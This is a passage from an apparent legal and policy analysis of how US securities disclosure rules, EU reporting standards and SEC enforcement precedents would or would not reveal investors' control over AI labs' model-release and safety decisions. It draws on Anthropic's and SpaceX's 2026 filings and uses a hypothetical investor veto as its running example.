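The fourth statement deserves the most scrutiny because a lab could defend every word of it. The board can vote to postpone, but the statement implies that the vote is final and omits the fact that would correct that impression.

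Anthropic's early descriptions of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are a milder case. They omitted the size of the majority stockholders would need to overrule the trustees, but a claim that they were half-truths is weak because they disclosed that stockholders had this power. Private investors may also have seen the full terms before they bought.

Anyone suing the invented lab would also have to show that the omitted fact is itself material. In *Basic*, the appeals court reasoned that denying a fact makes it material, but the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. A false statement about an insignificant fact is not securities fraud. A lab could therefore claim that its safety board has the final say, later admit that this was untrue, and defend itself by arguing that the veto was worth only 0.01% of the company.

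That defence would probably fail for a lab that had used its governance to attract investors. Matrixx had issued a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam, though it had conducted none on loss of smell. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* describes that release as central to the Court's analysis. A reasonable investor might likewise care less about the veto's cash value than about managers misdescribing who runs the company. The investor would still have to prove under Rule 10b-5 that the managers meant to deceive or were reckless, but Section 11 requires no such proof against the company.

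A lab that wants to keep an investor veto private is safest if it doesn't discuss its safety governance. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Matrixx*, in a passage quoted by the National Law Review, that companies can control what they must disclose under the anti-fraud provisions "by controlling what they say to the market". The half-truth rule therefore requires the most disclosure from labs that describe their safety governance in detail, and none from a lab that has the same veto but never mentions a safety board.

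### Standards that count harm to outsiders

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 instead uses double materiality, under which a company must report a matter if it affects the company's finances or if the company's activities significantly affect people or the environment. The second condition is a form of public-interest materiality, a test of whether a fact matters to people exposed to a company's conduct, even if it does not affect the share price.

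Under the reporting standards that the European Commission adopted in 2023, a company decides whether a possible harm is material by judging its likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how hard it would be to put right. Where the harm could violate human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood. The risk of a $2 trillion disaster in the example above would probably be material, even at odds of one in a thousand and with no effect on the company's accounts.

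The EU has since narrowed the directive. Amendments adopted in February 2026 limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual revenue, which removes most of the roughly 50,000 companies originally covered. Parent companies from outside the EU must report from the 2028 financial year, but only if they earn more than €450 million a year in the EU and have a large enough subsidiary or branch there. The Commission has also been cutting the number of facts that companies must report, but the double materiality requirement remains.

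The largest American labs may well earn enough in Europe to fall within the narrowed rules, but their reports might not reveal investors' vetoes. The standards cover the harm a company may do to outsiders and how it manages that risk, without specifically requiring it to disclose the terms of its investment agreements. A lab could report at length that its models might endanger the public and describe its safety board, yet not mention that an investor can stop the board from postponing a release.

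Other standards differ in the same way. The Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards many companies use voluntarily, asks companies to report their most significant effects on the economy, the environment and people. The International Sustainability Standards Board, whose rules a growing number of countries are adopting, requires only information that matters to investors, as American law does.

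### Whether to extend the American test

The strongest reason to extend the materiality test beyond shareholders is that they have $60 million at stake, while others have $2 billion. If disclosure is meant to let people protect themselves, it is odd to ask only whether the fact matters to the group with less at stake. Shareholders may even benefit from the term that endangers everyone else, in which case they have no reason to press for its disclosure.

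The statute also offers some support. The provision at issue in *TSC* lets the SEC make rules "in the public interest or for the protection of investors", and the "or" could be read as making the public interest a separate ground for rules. Congress has already used securities filings for more than protecting investors. In 2010 it told companies to report whether minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, in order to reduce the money reaching armed groups. Many companies could not trace their minerals. A lab could report investors' control rights more easily, because it already has its own contracts.

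But the reasonable investor is a useful legal standard partly because investors have a definite decision to make, whether to buy, sell or vote, and a court can ask whether a fact would matter to it. It is much less clear what a reasonable member of the public is deciding. Customers choosing products, staff choosing employers and legislators choosing laws would each want different facts. A lab asked to disclose whatever might matter to any of them would face something close to the "might" standard that the Supreme Court rejected in 1976, and would probably release a mass of trivial information, as the Court feared companies would.

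Enforcement would be difficult too. Investors can measure their loss by the fall in a share price, but there is no comparable measure for an undisclosed veto that harms nobody. The SEC's staff are experts in accounts and markets, not in whether a model is safe to release. Companies would also challenge the SEC's authority and invoke their right to free speech. In the minerals case, a federal appeals court held that the government could not force companies to state that their products had not been found "conflict free". Labs could raise the same objection to a rule that required them to call their own governance unsafe, but a rule that required them to state who holds a veto would be easier to defend because it asks only for a plain fact.

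Extending the test would also miss labs that stay private, as OpenAI still does, because they could avoid public filings. The EU cut back its rules largely because companies complained about the cost of a broad reporting duty, which is another reason for caution.

These objections are strong against rewriting materiality for every company and subject, but much weaker against a short list of contract terms that frontier labs must disclose whether or not investors would care. The legislature would already have decided what belongs on the list, so no one would have to imagine what a reasonable member of the public wants to know. The list would also apply equally to labs that advertise their safety boards and labs that never mention one.

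## What current filing rules reveal and omit

A list of terms that labs must disclose would be unnecessary if existing rules already made those terms public. The invented lab whose investor can veto any postponement for safety reasons longer than a month could write that veto into its charter, an investment agreement or a cloud contract. Once the lab's shares trade on a US exchange, the SEC's rules treat the veto differently depending on which document contains it.

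Six rules matter most. Except for the one in Form 8-K, the numbered items are part of Regulation S-K, which governs what companies report outside their financial statements.

| Rule | Trigger | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Item 601(b)(10), contracts filed as exhibits | A material contract outside the ordinary course of business that the company still has to perform | Most ordinary-course contracts |
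| Form 8-K Item 1.01, current reports | Signing or materially amending such a contract; report due in four business days | Ordinary-course contracts |
| Item 403, ownership table | Owning more than 5 percent of a class of voting stock | Nonvoting stock |
| Item 404, related-person transactions | A deal above $120,000 in which a director, executive, 5 percent voting holder or close relative has a material interest | Investors without votes |
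| Item 105, risk factors | A material risk to people who buy the shares | No duty to name or quote the contract behind the risk |
| Schedule 13D, filed by the investor | Acquiring more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting class; due in five business days | Nonvoting stock; many passive and pre-listing holders can file a shorter form |

### Exhibits and ordinary business

A listed company has to file its whole charter, so a veto written there becomes public in full. For most other agreements, the relevant rule is Item 601(b)(10). According to the law firm Cravath, it covers material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business that the company will perform at or after filing. Selling an investor a veto over safety decisions is not part of a lab's ordinary business, so a listed lab would have to file an investment agreement containing one if it was material.

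A cloud contract is different, because AI labs buy computing all the time. A company can keep a contract of a kind that ordinarily accompanies its business private unless it falls into one of four categories:

- contracts with certain insiders, including directors, officers and shareholders named in the filing
- contracts on which the business substantially depends, such as one to buy most of its supplies
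- purchases or sales of property or equipment worth more than 15 percent of the company's fixed assets
- material leases of property described in the filing

Even then, the company can leave out a contract that is immaterial in amount or significance. The veto could therefore stay private because the rest of the contract is routine, although a careful lawyer might object that the veto makes the contract no longer ordinary.

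Anthropic's 33 exhibits follow this pattern. Rijo lists a chip lease, a credit agreement, severance terms, a donation-matching plan and two office leases among the material contracts. The office leases are now public, but Anthropic's cloud contract with Google is not. Anthropic probably treats its cloud contracts as ordinary business. It could also argue that it depends on no single supplier, since it describes its computing as one interchangeable pool. That argument is easier to make about Microsoft than about Amazon or Google.

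The ordinary-course exception also limits current reports. A listed company that signs or materially amends a material contract outside the ordinary course must describe it on Form 8-K within four business days, though it can usually file the contract itself later. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on June 16, reported one such agreement and attached it. A company that classes a contract as ordinary normally doesn't have to announce it or file the text.

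### What a company can black out

Until 2019, a company that wanted to redact part of a filed contract had to apply to the SEC for confidential treatment. A rule change by the SEC (2019) let companies redact without applying. They must mark each omission with brackets, flag the omissions in the exhibit index and put a notice on the contract's first page. At first they also had to believe that publication would probably cause competitive harm, but the SEC dropped that condition in 2020, according to Troutman's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts*. A company can now redact information that is not material if it customarily and actually treats that information as private.

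The invented lab might be able to black out the veto under this test, because its lawyers had calculated that the veto changed the company's value by about a hundredth of one percent, and labs usually keep such terms confidential. Readers would see that something had been redacted, but not what it was. The lab could also leave out an immaterial schedule, as long as it briefly identified the contents. Investment agreements sometimes list the decisions that need consent in a schedule, so this could remove the most informative page.

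Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the capacity units tied to Amazon's, its chip prices and several conversion prices. By relying on this provision, Anthropic took the position that none of these figures is material, which is hard to reconcile with how much money depends on the targets. Anthropic's best argument is that investors already know the targets exist and what happens if it misses them, so the exact numbers add little to the total mix of information. But without the numbers, outsiders cannot judge whether a postponement would endanger the funding.

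SEC staff can check a company's redactions by obtaining an unredacted copy and sending a letter that asks the company to justify what it removed, as the law firm Skadden (2024) explains. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) reports that in an initial public offering, the staff keep these letters confidential for at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect. Anthropic listed on November 19, so its letters cannot appear before mid-December 2026. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff questioned the blacked-out targets or the missing cloud contracts.

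### Investors without votes

The ownership table covers directors, executives and anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting stock. The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' company therefore count as major holders of Anthropic, although each owns a single share with no economic value. Amazon does not, despite its large investment.

The rule on related-person transactions uses the same definition. It would cover a $130,000 consulting contract with a director's sister but not Amazon's cloud contract, which is worth at least $110 billion. Cape Fear Advisors observed that Anthropic's largest relationships fall outside the sections of the prospectus meant to show dealings with insiders. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested raising the rule's $120,000 threshold to match materiality better, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company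 Disclosures*. That would exempt more small transactions from disclosure, but it would not extend the rule to nonvoting investors.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that a preliminary version of the prospectus gave projected stakes for Amazon and Google. But the prospectus had no single section setting out each investor's dealings with Anthropic. Accounting standards define a related party more broadly, including anyone who can significantly influence management, but Anthropic must first judge whether that describes Amazon or Google.

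Nonvoting stock may also have helped keep the cloud contracts private. Companies must file some ordinary contracts, including those with shareholders named in the registration statement. If "named" means only listed in the ownership table, the requirement doesn't cover Amazon's and Google's contracts. If it means named anywhere in the document, there is a respectable argument that Anthropic should have filed them.

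Schedule 13D requires the investor to disclose why it bought the shares and what changes it plans (Item 4), along with any contracts relating to the company's securities, such as agreements on voting or on who may nominate directors (Item 6). The rule does not apply to nonvoting classes. It counts voting shares that an investor can acquire within 60 days, but Amazon and Google generally cannot convert their Class N shares into voting shares while they keep them.

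Even an investor with voting rights could leave a parity clause in a cloud contract out of its Schedule 13D, because the contract does not relate to shares. Investors who bought their shares before a company listed can generally file the shorter Schedule 13G, which has no item on contracts. The first Schedule 13G filings from Anthropic's early backers will be due in February 2027.

### Risk factors

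Item 105 is the broadest of the six rules because it requires a company to discuss any material risk, whatever kind of contract creates it. Anthropic's warnings about its suppliers' priorities and Broadcom's conflicts of interest are examples. Readers can learn from such warnings where to look, but the company need not identify the clause, the holder or the trigger. The invented lab could write that some investors "may have interests that differ from ours" without mentioning the veto.

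A lab could face a shareholder lawsuit if it described an investor's interference as merely possible after the investor had used its veto. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over similar warnings. Facebook had said outsiders might misuse its users' data when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so.

Risk factors may become less specific. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and the head of its corporate disclosure division have criticised them as too long and defensive, and suggested remedies including standardised baseline risks, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). Standard text would spare readers many pages of boilerplate, but it could also give a lab a safe paragraph to use instead of describing its own investors.

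### Labs that stay private

None of this applies to a lab that has neither listed its shares nor had to register them. A US company with more than $10 million in assets has to register a class of shares once 2,000 people hold it, or once 500 people who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise hold it. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count, and an investment fund normally counts as one holder. A lab can therefore raise tens of billions of dollars from a few large companies and funds without reaching the threshold.

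When a private company sells shares, it usually files a short notice called Form D. The notice names the company's directors and executives and gives the amount raised. The company does not have to include the names of the investors or the terms they obtained.

State law makes a little more public. A Delaware corporation has to file its charter with the state, and anyone can buy a copy, so the public could read some of Anthropic's governance rules before its offering. But a charter can leave details to a private agreement, as Anthropic's did with the list of matters that needed its investor director's approval.

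Going public makes a lab disclose much of what it could withhold as a private company, but the disclosure comes late. Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on October 26, 2026, which gave outsiders 24 days to read its contracts before trading began. Companies often end their early investors' vetoes when they list, so the public may never learn which vetoes were in force when the lab made its earlier release decisions. If OpenAI abandons its planned listing before filing publicly, its draft registration statement can stay confidential.

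### How Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft report their stakes

A listed investor has to report what is material to its own shareholders, even if the lab it backs is private. For Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, that mostly means the value of their stakes.

Amazon gives the most detail about Anthropic. At the end of September, it held $146.2 billion in Anthropic convertible notes and $92.5 billion in nonvoting preferred stock, for a total of $238.7 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Amazon valued Anthropic at about $79.44 a share for the notes and $56.40 for the stock. The values differ because Amazon estimates the notes' fair value every quarter, taking expected share offerings into account, but carries the stock at the last observable price, which came from a funding round in May and June. Anthropic carried the same notes as a debt of $130.5 billion, $15.7 billion less than Amazon's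 figure.

Alphabet does not name Anthropic in its filings. It discloses a $20.0 billion cloud commitment from "a private company" and attributes investment gains largely to an unnamed private company. It does not state the value of its Anthropic stake, but the stake can be worth no more than all its private holdings combined, which equal about 31 percent of its annual revenue.

Microsoft does not name Anthropic in its 2026 filings either. It reports more about OpenAI, because it records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses in its accounts. For the quarter that ended in September 2025, it reported that OpenAI's losses had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. A shareholder could estimate from that figure how fast OpenAI was losing money, but could not learn whether Microsoft could release a model that OpenAI had decided to hold back.

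An investor's filings are more useful when a condition on its investment involves enough money to matter to its own shareholders. The best example is SoftBank's disclosure that it might halve its investment in OpenAI. An investor has much less reason to report a right that costs it nothing, such as receiving a model a week early.

### SpaceX's case for not filing its Anthropic contracts

In an unusually visible test of the ordinary-course exception, SEC staff asked SpaceX in 2026 to defend its use of it. SpaceX had submitted a draft registration statement on March 30, and the staff replied on April 24 with 56 comments. Usvyatsky and McKenna note that opening letters averaged 22 comments in a recent Deloitte sample of 50 offerings.

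Anthropic's May 6 announcement of its computing deal with SpaceX gave the amount of computing but not the price, duration or exit terms. SpaceX's public registration statement of May 20 disclosed all three. According to the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg based the headline of *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) on those figures.

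On May 28, Musk wrote on X that the deal was a 180-day lease, after which either side could end it on 90 days' notice. He added that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", and that SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing became very scarce.

The SEC's staff wrote to SpaceX the next day. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reproduces the comment. The staff noted that SpaceX had revised its filing in response to an earlier comment, and that the revisions included the monthly price. The staff's earlier questions had probably helped make the price public. The staff then asked SpaceX to explain "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement" and cited Item 601(b)(10).

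SpaceX's lawyers replied on June 1, the next working day. According to Cape Fear Advisors, they said SpaceX had signed the agreements in the ordinary course of business, so it had to file them only if they belonged to one of the four categories. The relevant category was substantial dependence, and SpaceX gave two reasons why its business did not depend on Anthropic. First, advanced computing was so scarce that SpaceX could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Second, either company could leave the agreements on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", which SpaceX called "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

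SpaceX listed on June 12 without filing the agreements. The SEC released the letters on July 13, so people who bought shares in the offering could not read them first. The staff's decision not to delay the offering doesn't mean they endorsed the argument.

The point about finding other customers is fair, since a company with other customers waiting does not depend on any one of them. The notice clause is less convincing, because a customer that can leave on three months' notice makes a company's income less secure. The final prospectus added an initial three-month period before either side could give notice, so SpaceX was sure of only about six months of payments, or at most $7.5 billion of the $45 billion in the headlines.

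Cape Fear Advisors argue that SpaceX could not treat the contracts as central when selling its shares but as ordinary when deciding what to file. At the full June rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $15 billion a year. SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. If Anthropic's payments were added to that total, they would make up 45 percent of revenue, just short of the "major part" that the rule gives as an example of dependence.

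SpaceX's position became harder to defend after June:

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's registration statement, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total over the term | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
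| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

The amendments kept the 90-day clause, but neither company could use it before 2027. SpaceX's June argument had relied on the right to leave, which the amendments postponed by about five months while more than doubling the payments. At the full new rate, Anthropic would supply 49 percent of SpaceX's revenue if SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. Including the $920 million a month that Google agreed to pay from October would lower that share to 43 percent.

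SpaceX's filings never set out the new terms. Its August report described its cloud agreements collectively as running for "a number of months" before either side could give notice, which would fit the old terms or the new ones. That report attributed 19.5 percent of second-quarter revenue to "Customer B", and the October report put the customer's third-quarter share at 34.5 percent. Accounting standards require a company to disclose that one customer supplies a tenth or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's finding that Customer B was Anthropic, which had overtaken the US government.

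SpaceX filed ten current reports between its prospectus and the end of October. Only one covered a new material agreement, the merger with the coding company Cursor. The public learned of the amended computing terms because the customer happened to be selling shares too.

Anthropic summarised those terms but did not file the contracts either, so outsiders can't check Musk's claim that SpaceX may reclaim the computing capacity if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Publishing one page of the contracts would settle whether the claim is true.

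### Eighteen ties, four named by both sides

Cape Fear Advisors also compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 with everything its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the SEC in 2026. The newsletter counted 18 ties:

| Who names the other party | Ties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the other company | 4 | Akamai |
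| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave |

Several entries agree with other published records. SpaceX's registration statement names Anthropic, in the passage Willison reproduces, and Anthropic's exhibits include agreements with Amazon and Broadcom. Still, the figure of four out of 18 is less precise than it looks. The newsletter counts relationships rather than companies, so Google's shares and its cloud contract count as two. It gives the SpaceX deal the same weight as a much smaller one. It also covers only one calendar year of the partners' filings, so Nvidia appears not to have named Anthropic, although it did so in November 2025.

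Whether a filing names a company is also a weak measure of how much it discloses. Alphabet revealed the size of a $20.0 billion commitment without naming the customer, whereas SpaceX named Anthropic but kept the contract private. The count is better evidence that readers need both companies' filings than of how much remains hidden.

Suppliers tend to name Anthropic in their filings when its business makes up a large share of their revenue. Of the seven suppliers that Cape Fear Advisors compared, the four most dependent on Anthropic had all named it in a 2026 filing. Alphabet and Microsoft, which depend on it far less, had not. Amazon is also less dependent than those four but had named it, perhaps because its investment is so large. Seven companies are too few to establish a threshold, but the result fits a test based on each company's own size.

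Under the materiality test, one party may have to disclose a contract that the other can leave out. Anthropic has committed to spend about $11.6 billion over seven years with Akamai, which runs a network for delivering internet content and sells cloud computing. Akamai reported the agreement because it had become "no longer immaterial in amount or significance to the Company". The contract is little more than 1 percent of Anthropic's total commitments, and Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai.

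This test can leave out relationships that matter for safety. A very large investor is the most able to influence a lab, but it has the least need to describe the relationship because the lab is a small part of its business. The information then has to come from the lab's own filing, and a private lab has none.

### Changes the SEC proposed in 2026

SpaceX and Anthropic filed under the existing rules. Several of the SEC's 2026 proposals would reduce what they have to report from now on.

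The SEC proposal most important for labs, issued in May, would reserve the fullest reporting duties for companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and at least 60 consecutive months of reporting, according to Haughey (2026), in *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals*. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, but it would stay out of the top category until late 2031. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings* describes reduced or no requirements for the lighter category in several areas, including risk factors, related-party transactions and corporate governance. The waiting period would help small companies adjust to being public, but it would also apply to some of the largest companies in the world during the years when their models may change most.

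Another May proposal would let companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. The half-yearly form would still include required exhibits and material changes to risk factors, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. But a company could wait until August to file a contract it signed in January. Form 8-K would still require companies to announce contracts outside the ordinary course of business sooner, so the delay would matter most for an ordinary-course contract on which the company substantially depends.

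In November, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed further amendments. They mainly concern pay but would also amend Items 403, 404 and 601. The existing requirements remain in force in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

### Which rights become public

How much the public learns depends on the type of right and on whether the lab has listed its shares:

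| Kind of right | Listed lab | Private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and board appointments in the charter | Public in full | Public if someone obtains the charter from the state |
| Vetoes in investment agreements | Usually public if they survive the listing and the company considers them material | Usually hidden |
| Conditions on funding | Existence and consequences public; targets often blacked out | Public only if the investor or the lab announces them |
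| Minimum spending and exit terms for computing | Large totals and some exit terms public; contracts often unfiled | Sometimes visible in a listed supplier's accounts |
| A partner's right to hold or release a model | Perhaps a summary; the text is public only if the lab files the contract | Known from announcements, leaks and lawsuits |
| Parity, early access, and notice before withdrawal or suspension | Rarely public, because they usually sit in ordinary cloud contracts | Almost never public |
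| Pressure without a written right | Never covered as such | Never covered |

Current filing rules reveal the most about rights attached to shares, because Congress and the SEC designed them for people who buy shares. They reveal a fair amount about large debts and spending commitments, which affect the shares' value. They reveal the least about the terms on which a lab hands over, launches or withdraws its models. Those terms come closest to a safety decision, but they look like ordinary software sales terms.

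A lab would therefore have a good chance of hiding the hypothetical veto without breaking any rule. It could give the investor nonvoting stock, put the veto in a cloud contract, treat that contract as ordinary business and include a general warning about its partners' interests. If SEC staff asked for the contract, the lab could make SpaceX's argument, and the public would see the exchange only after the shares had begun trading.

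## How undisclosed control has been punished

The invented lab stays within the law only if its lawyers classify every contract correctly and nobody at the company overstates its safety governance. Otherwise, the SEC can bring a case, and what it must prove depends on the rule. Under some rules, filing late or omitting a required item is a violation whatever the reason. Under parts of the Securities Act and the rule on proxy statements, the SEC must show a misleading statement and at least negligence. Rule 10b-5 requires more, either intent or recklessness.

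The SEC has used all of these rules against people who hid their influence over a company. Most settled without admitting or denying the findings, so few of the facts below have been tested at trial. None of the cases concerns an investor's power over an AI model.

### Investors who hid their plans

In February 2022 HG Vora, a New York investment adviser, reported that it owned 5.6 percent of the trucking company Ryder and certified that it did not intend to influence or control the company. According to the SEC (2024), it had formed that intention by April 26, by which time it owned 9.9 percent. It had to report the change by May 6 but waited until May 13, the day it offered to buy all of Ryder for $86 a share. Before reporting it, HG Vora bought swaps that gave it the gains on another 450,000 shares. It paid a $950,000 penalty in March 2024, an amount it would have earned on the swaps alone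 if Ryder's share price had risen by $2.11.

Other investors filed their reports and then let them go out of date. In March 2015 the SEC charged eight officers, directors and large shareholders who had been working to take three listed companies private. Berjaya Lottery Management, a Hong Kong company, waited eight months to reveal its plan and paid $75,000. Shuipan Lin, who ran the Chinese company Exceed, also filed a first ownership report about 19 months late and paid $30,000. The penalties listed in the SEC's *Corporate Insiders Charged for Failing to Update Disclosures Involving “Going Private” Transactions* (2015) total $258,750. The agency's enforcement director said "stale, generic disclosures" that merely reserve the right to do a deal are not enough once an investor's plans have changed.

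An investor in a listed lab could be in a similar position if it held voting stock, reported a general interest in talking to management, and then tried to block a postponement. The SEC would also have to treat the postponement as a material change of plan, which is uncertain because the reporting form mainly covers mergers, board changes and other corporate transactions.

In September 2024 the SEC (2024) announced penalties against 23 investors and insiders who had filed late, and against two companies that had contributed to the failures. The penalties ranged from $10,000 to $750,000. Google's parent, Alphabet, paid the most, partly for a separate failure to report its shareholdings. It took in that much revenue roughly every 70 seconds that year. The duty to file on time applied whatever the reason for the trades and whether or not they made money.

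The SEC identified the 2024 group by running data analytics on filings. In the 2015 cases, staff noticed the violations while reviewing later deal documents, in which the companies had to recount how each transaction came about (Wachtell Lipton, 2015). Both methods rely on someone eventually filing a document with the true dates, but an investor that uses a veto in a cloud contract with an AI lab never has to file such a history.

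### Elon Musk's Twitter stake

The best-known case of this kind began on March 14, 2022, when a trust that Musk controls passed 5 percent ownership of Twitter. The trust had to disclose its stake by March 24. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2026), Musk told a Twitter director about the stake on March 27, expressed interest in joining the board and asked whether the director had ever considered taking the company private. By March 31, he had told Twitter's chair, its chief executive and another director that buying the company was one option. Twitter's leaders therefore knew about an investor's possible plans for control while shareholders who didn't know about them were still selling to him.

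The trust filed on April 4, eleven days late. It used the short form for investors with no control purpose, although Musk had accepted a board seat the day before, and switched to the long form on April 5. Twitter's shares rose 27 percent after the first filing. Between the deadline and that filing, the trust had spent more than $500 million on shares, and the SEC originally estimated that the delay had saved it $150 million.

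The agency sued in January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case* (2026) reported that, according to Musk's lawyer, the agency had asked for more than $200 million to settle a month earlier. In May 2026 it agreed to accept $1.5 million from the trust, drop the case against Musk personally, and give up its demand that he repay the $150 million. The SEC's *Consent Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) included an order for the trust to report future stakes above 5 percent within five business days, with copies of relevant agreements.

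Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement in July despite the serious doubts reported in *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement* (Gerut, 2026). The SEC had conceded that it had never before settled such a case with a trust but not its trustee or beneficiary, and Musk is both. The agency's lawyers cited the risk and cost of appeals, according to *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites ‘Red Flags’* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). They could also point out that the SEC had never won a larger penalty for this violation alone (The Next Web, 2026), but that is a weak defence of the amount because the earlier penalties were tiny.

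The SEC calls the ownership rule a "strict liability statute", so it did not need to prove that Musk meant to hide anything. Earlier in 2026 the court had refused to dismiss the case, rejecting Musk's argument that the reporting duty unconstitutionally forces people to speak. That ruling may matter more to labs than the penalty, because a company ordered to disclose who holds a veto would probably raise the same objection.

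Deception is harder to prove, but lawsuits alleging it can succeed. In March 2026, a San Francisco jury found in a separate private lawsuit that Musk had defrauded Twitter's shareholders after announcing the buyout, according to FOX 5 DC's *Elon Musk hit with $1.5M fine in Twitter disclosures settlement*.

The SEC has since made settling easier. In its *Consent Motion to Modify Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), the SEC said it had rescinded a settlement policy in May and asked the court to remove the related promises from Musk's judgment. The policy apparently barred people who settled from publicly denying the allegations. Without it, a lab could pay a penalty for hiding an investor's veto and still publicly insist that the veto never mattered.

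### Hidden insiders and hidden companies

In those cases, an investor hid its plans from the company's other shareholders. Companies and their insiders have also kept relationships secret, and the penalties have sometimes been much heavier.

Enron, the energy company that collapsed in December 2001, kept debts and losses in partnerships that it presented as independent. The SEC alleged in October 2002 that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, secretly controlled or profited from several of them, in violation of the fraud and reporting rules. Enron's own investigators found that Fastow had wanted to manage one of the partnerships, Chewco, but Enron would then have had to disclose his role to shareholders. A subordinate, Michael Kopper, took the job instead, because he was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply. Fastow pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2004, agreed to give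 up more than $23 million, and later received a six-year prison sentence.

Chewco shows how easily people can design an arrangement to avoid a rule that depends on formal rank. Today's ownership table has a similar weakness because it depends on votes. The comparison should go no further, since Amazon's and Google's large nonvoting stakes in Anthropic are public, while Fastow's interest in Chewco was secret.

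The drug company Valeant helped set up and finance Philidor, a mail-order pharmacy that sold its drugs, and in December 2014 paid $100 million for an option to buy it. Valeant told investors about the rapid growth of its existing products but not about its ties to Philidor or the pharmacy's part in that growth. On July 31, 2020, the SEC ordered the company to pay $45 million, and three former executives paid smaller amounts. The SEC used provisions of the Securities Act that cover careless misstatements, so it didn't have to prove that Valeant intended to deceive investors.

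The ride-hailing company Lyft paid $10 million in September 2023 for omitting a director's interest in a stock sale from its annual report for 2019. Shortly before Lyft listed its shares that year, the director arranged for a large shareholder to sell about $424 million of stock to a vehicle set up by an investment firm. The director was affiliated with the firm and received millions of dollars from it for the work. Lyft approved the sale and negotiated some of its terms. The omission violated the rule on disclosing related-person transactions, and there was no finding that Lyft had made a misleading statement.

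A false claim of independence can also violate securities law. James Craigie, a former chief executive of the consumer goods company Church & Dwight, stood for election as an independent director without telling the board about his close friendship with one of the company's senior executives. The two had taken holidays together at Craigie's expense. In September 2024, the SEC found that Craigie had caused the company's proxy statements to mislead shareholders about his independence. He paid $175,000 and accepted a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

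The case shows that a personal relationship can make the word "independent" misleading even without a contract or payment from the company. A listed lab might similarly mislead shareholders if it described a trustee or safety committee member with close ties to an investor as independent. But enforcement would help only if someone noticed the relationship, and Craigie's own board had not.

### Private companies and claims about AI

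The fraud rules apply to any sale of securities, so they cover private labs too. Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed its shares, raised more than $700 million from private investors. In March 2018 the SEC alleged that its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, when the company took in little more than $100,000. To settle, Holmes paid $500,000, accepted a ten-year ban from running public companies, returned 18.9 million shares, and gave up voting control of Theranos. The SEC can therefore use a fraud case to change who controls a private company, which it did not do in any of the late-filing cases.

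The SEC has applied the same rules to companies that exaggerated their AI. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, founder of the privately held shopping app Nate, for allegedly raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers were doing most of them by hand. Presto Automation, a listed company, said its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, but most orders still needed human help. The SEC found violations in January 2025 but imposed no penalty, citing Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

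The investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed in 2024 to pay a combined $400,000 for false or misleading claims about their own use of AI, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The SEC brought that case under a law that covers only investment advisers, so it is a poor precedent for a lab. In all of these cases the false claims were about what the technology did, but a lab could describe its model accurately and still mislead investors about who decides when to release it.

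The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that, following Sam Altman's dismissal and return as OpenAI's chief executive, the SEC was examining whether the company had misled investors. No public case appears to have followed.

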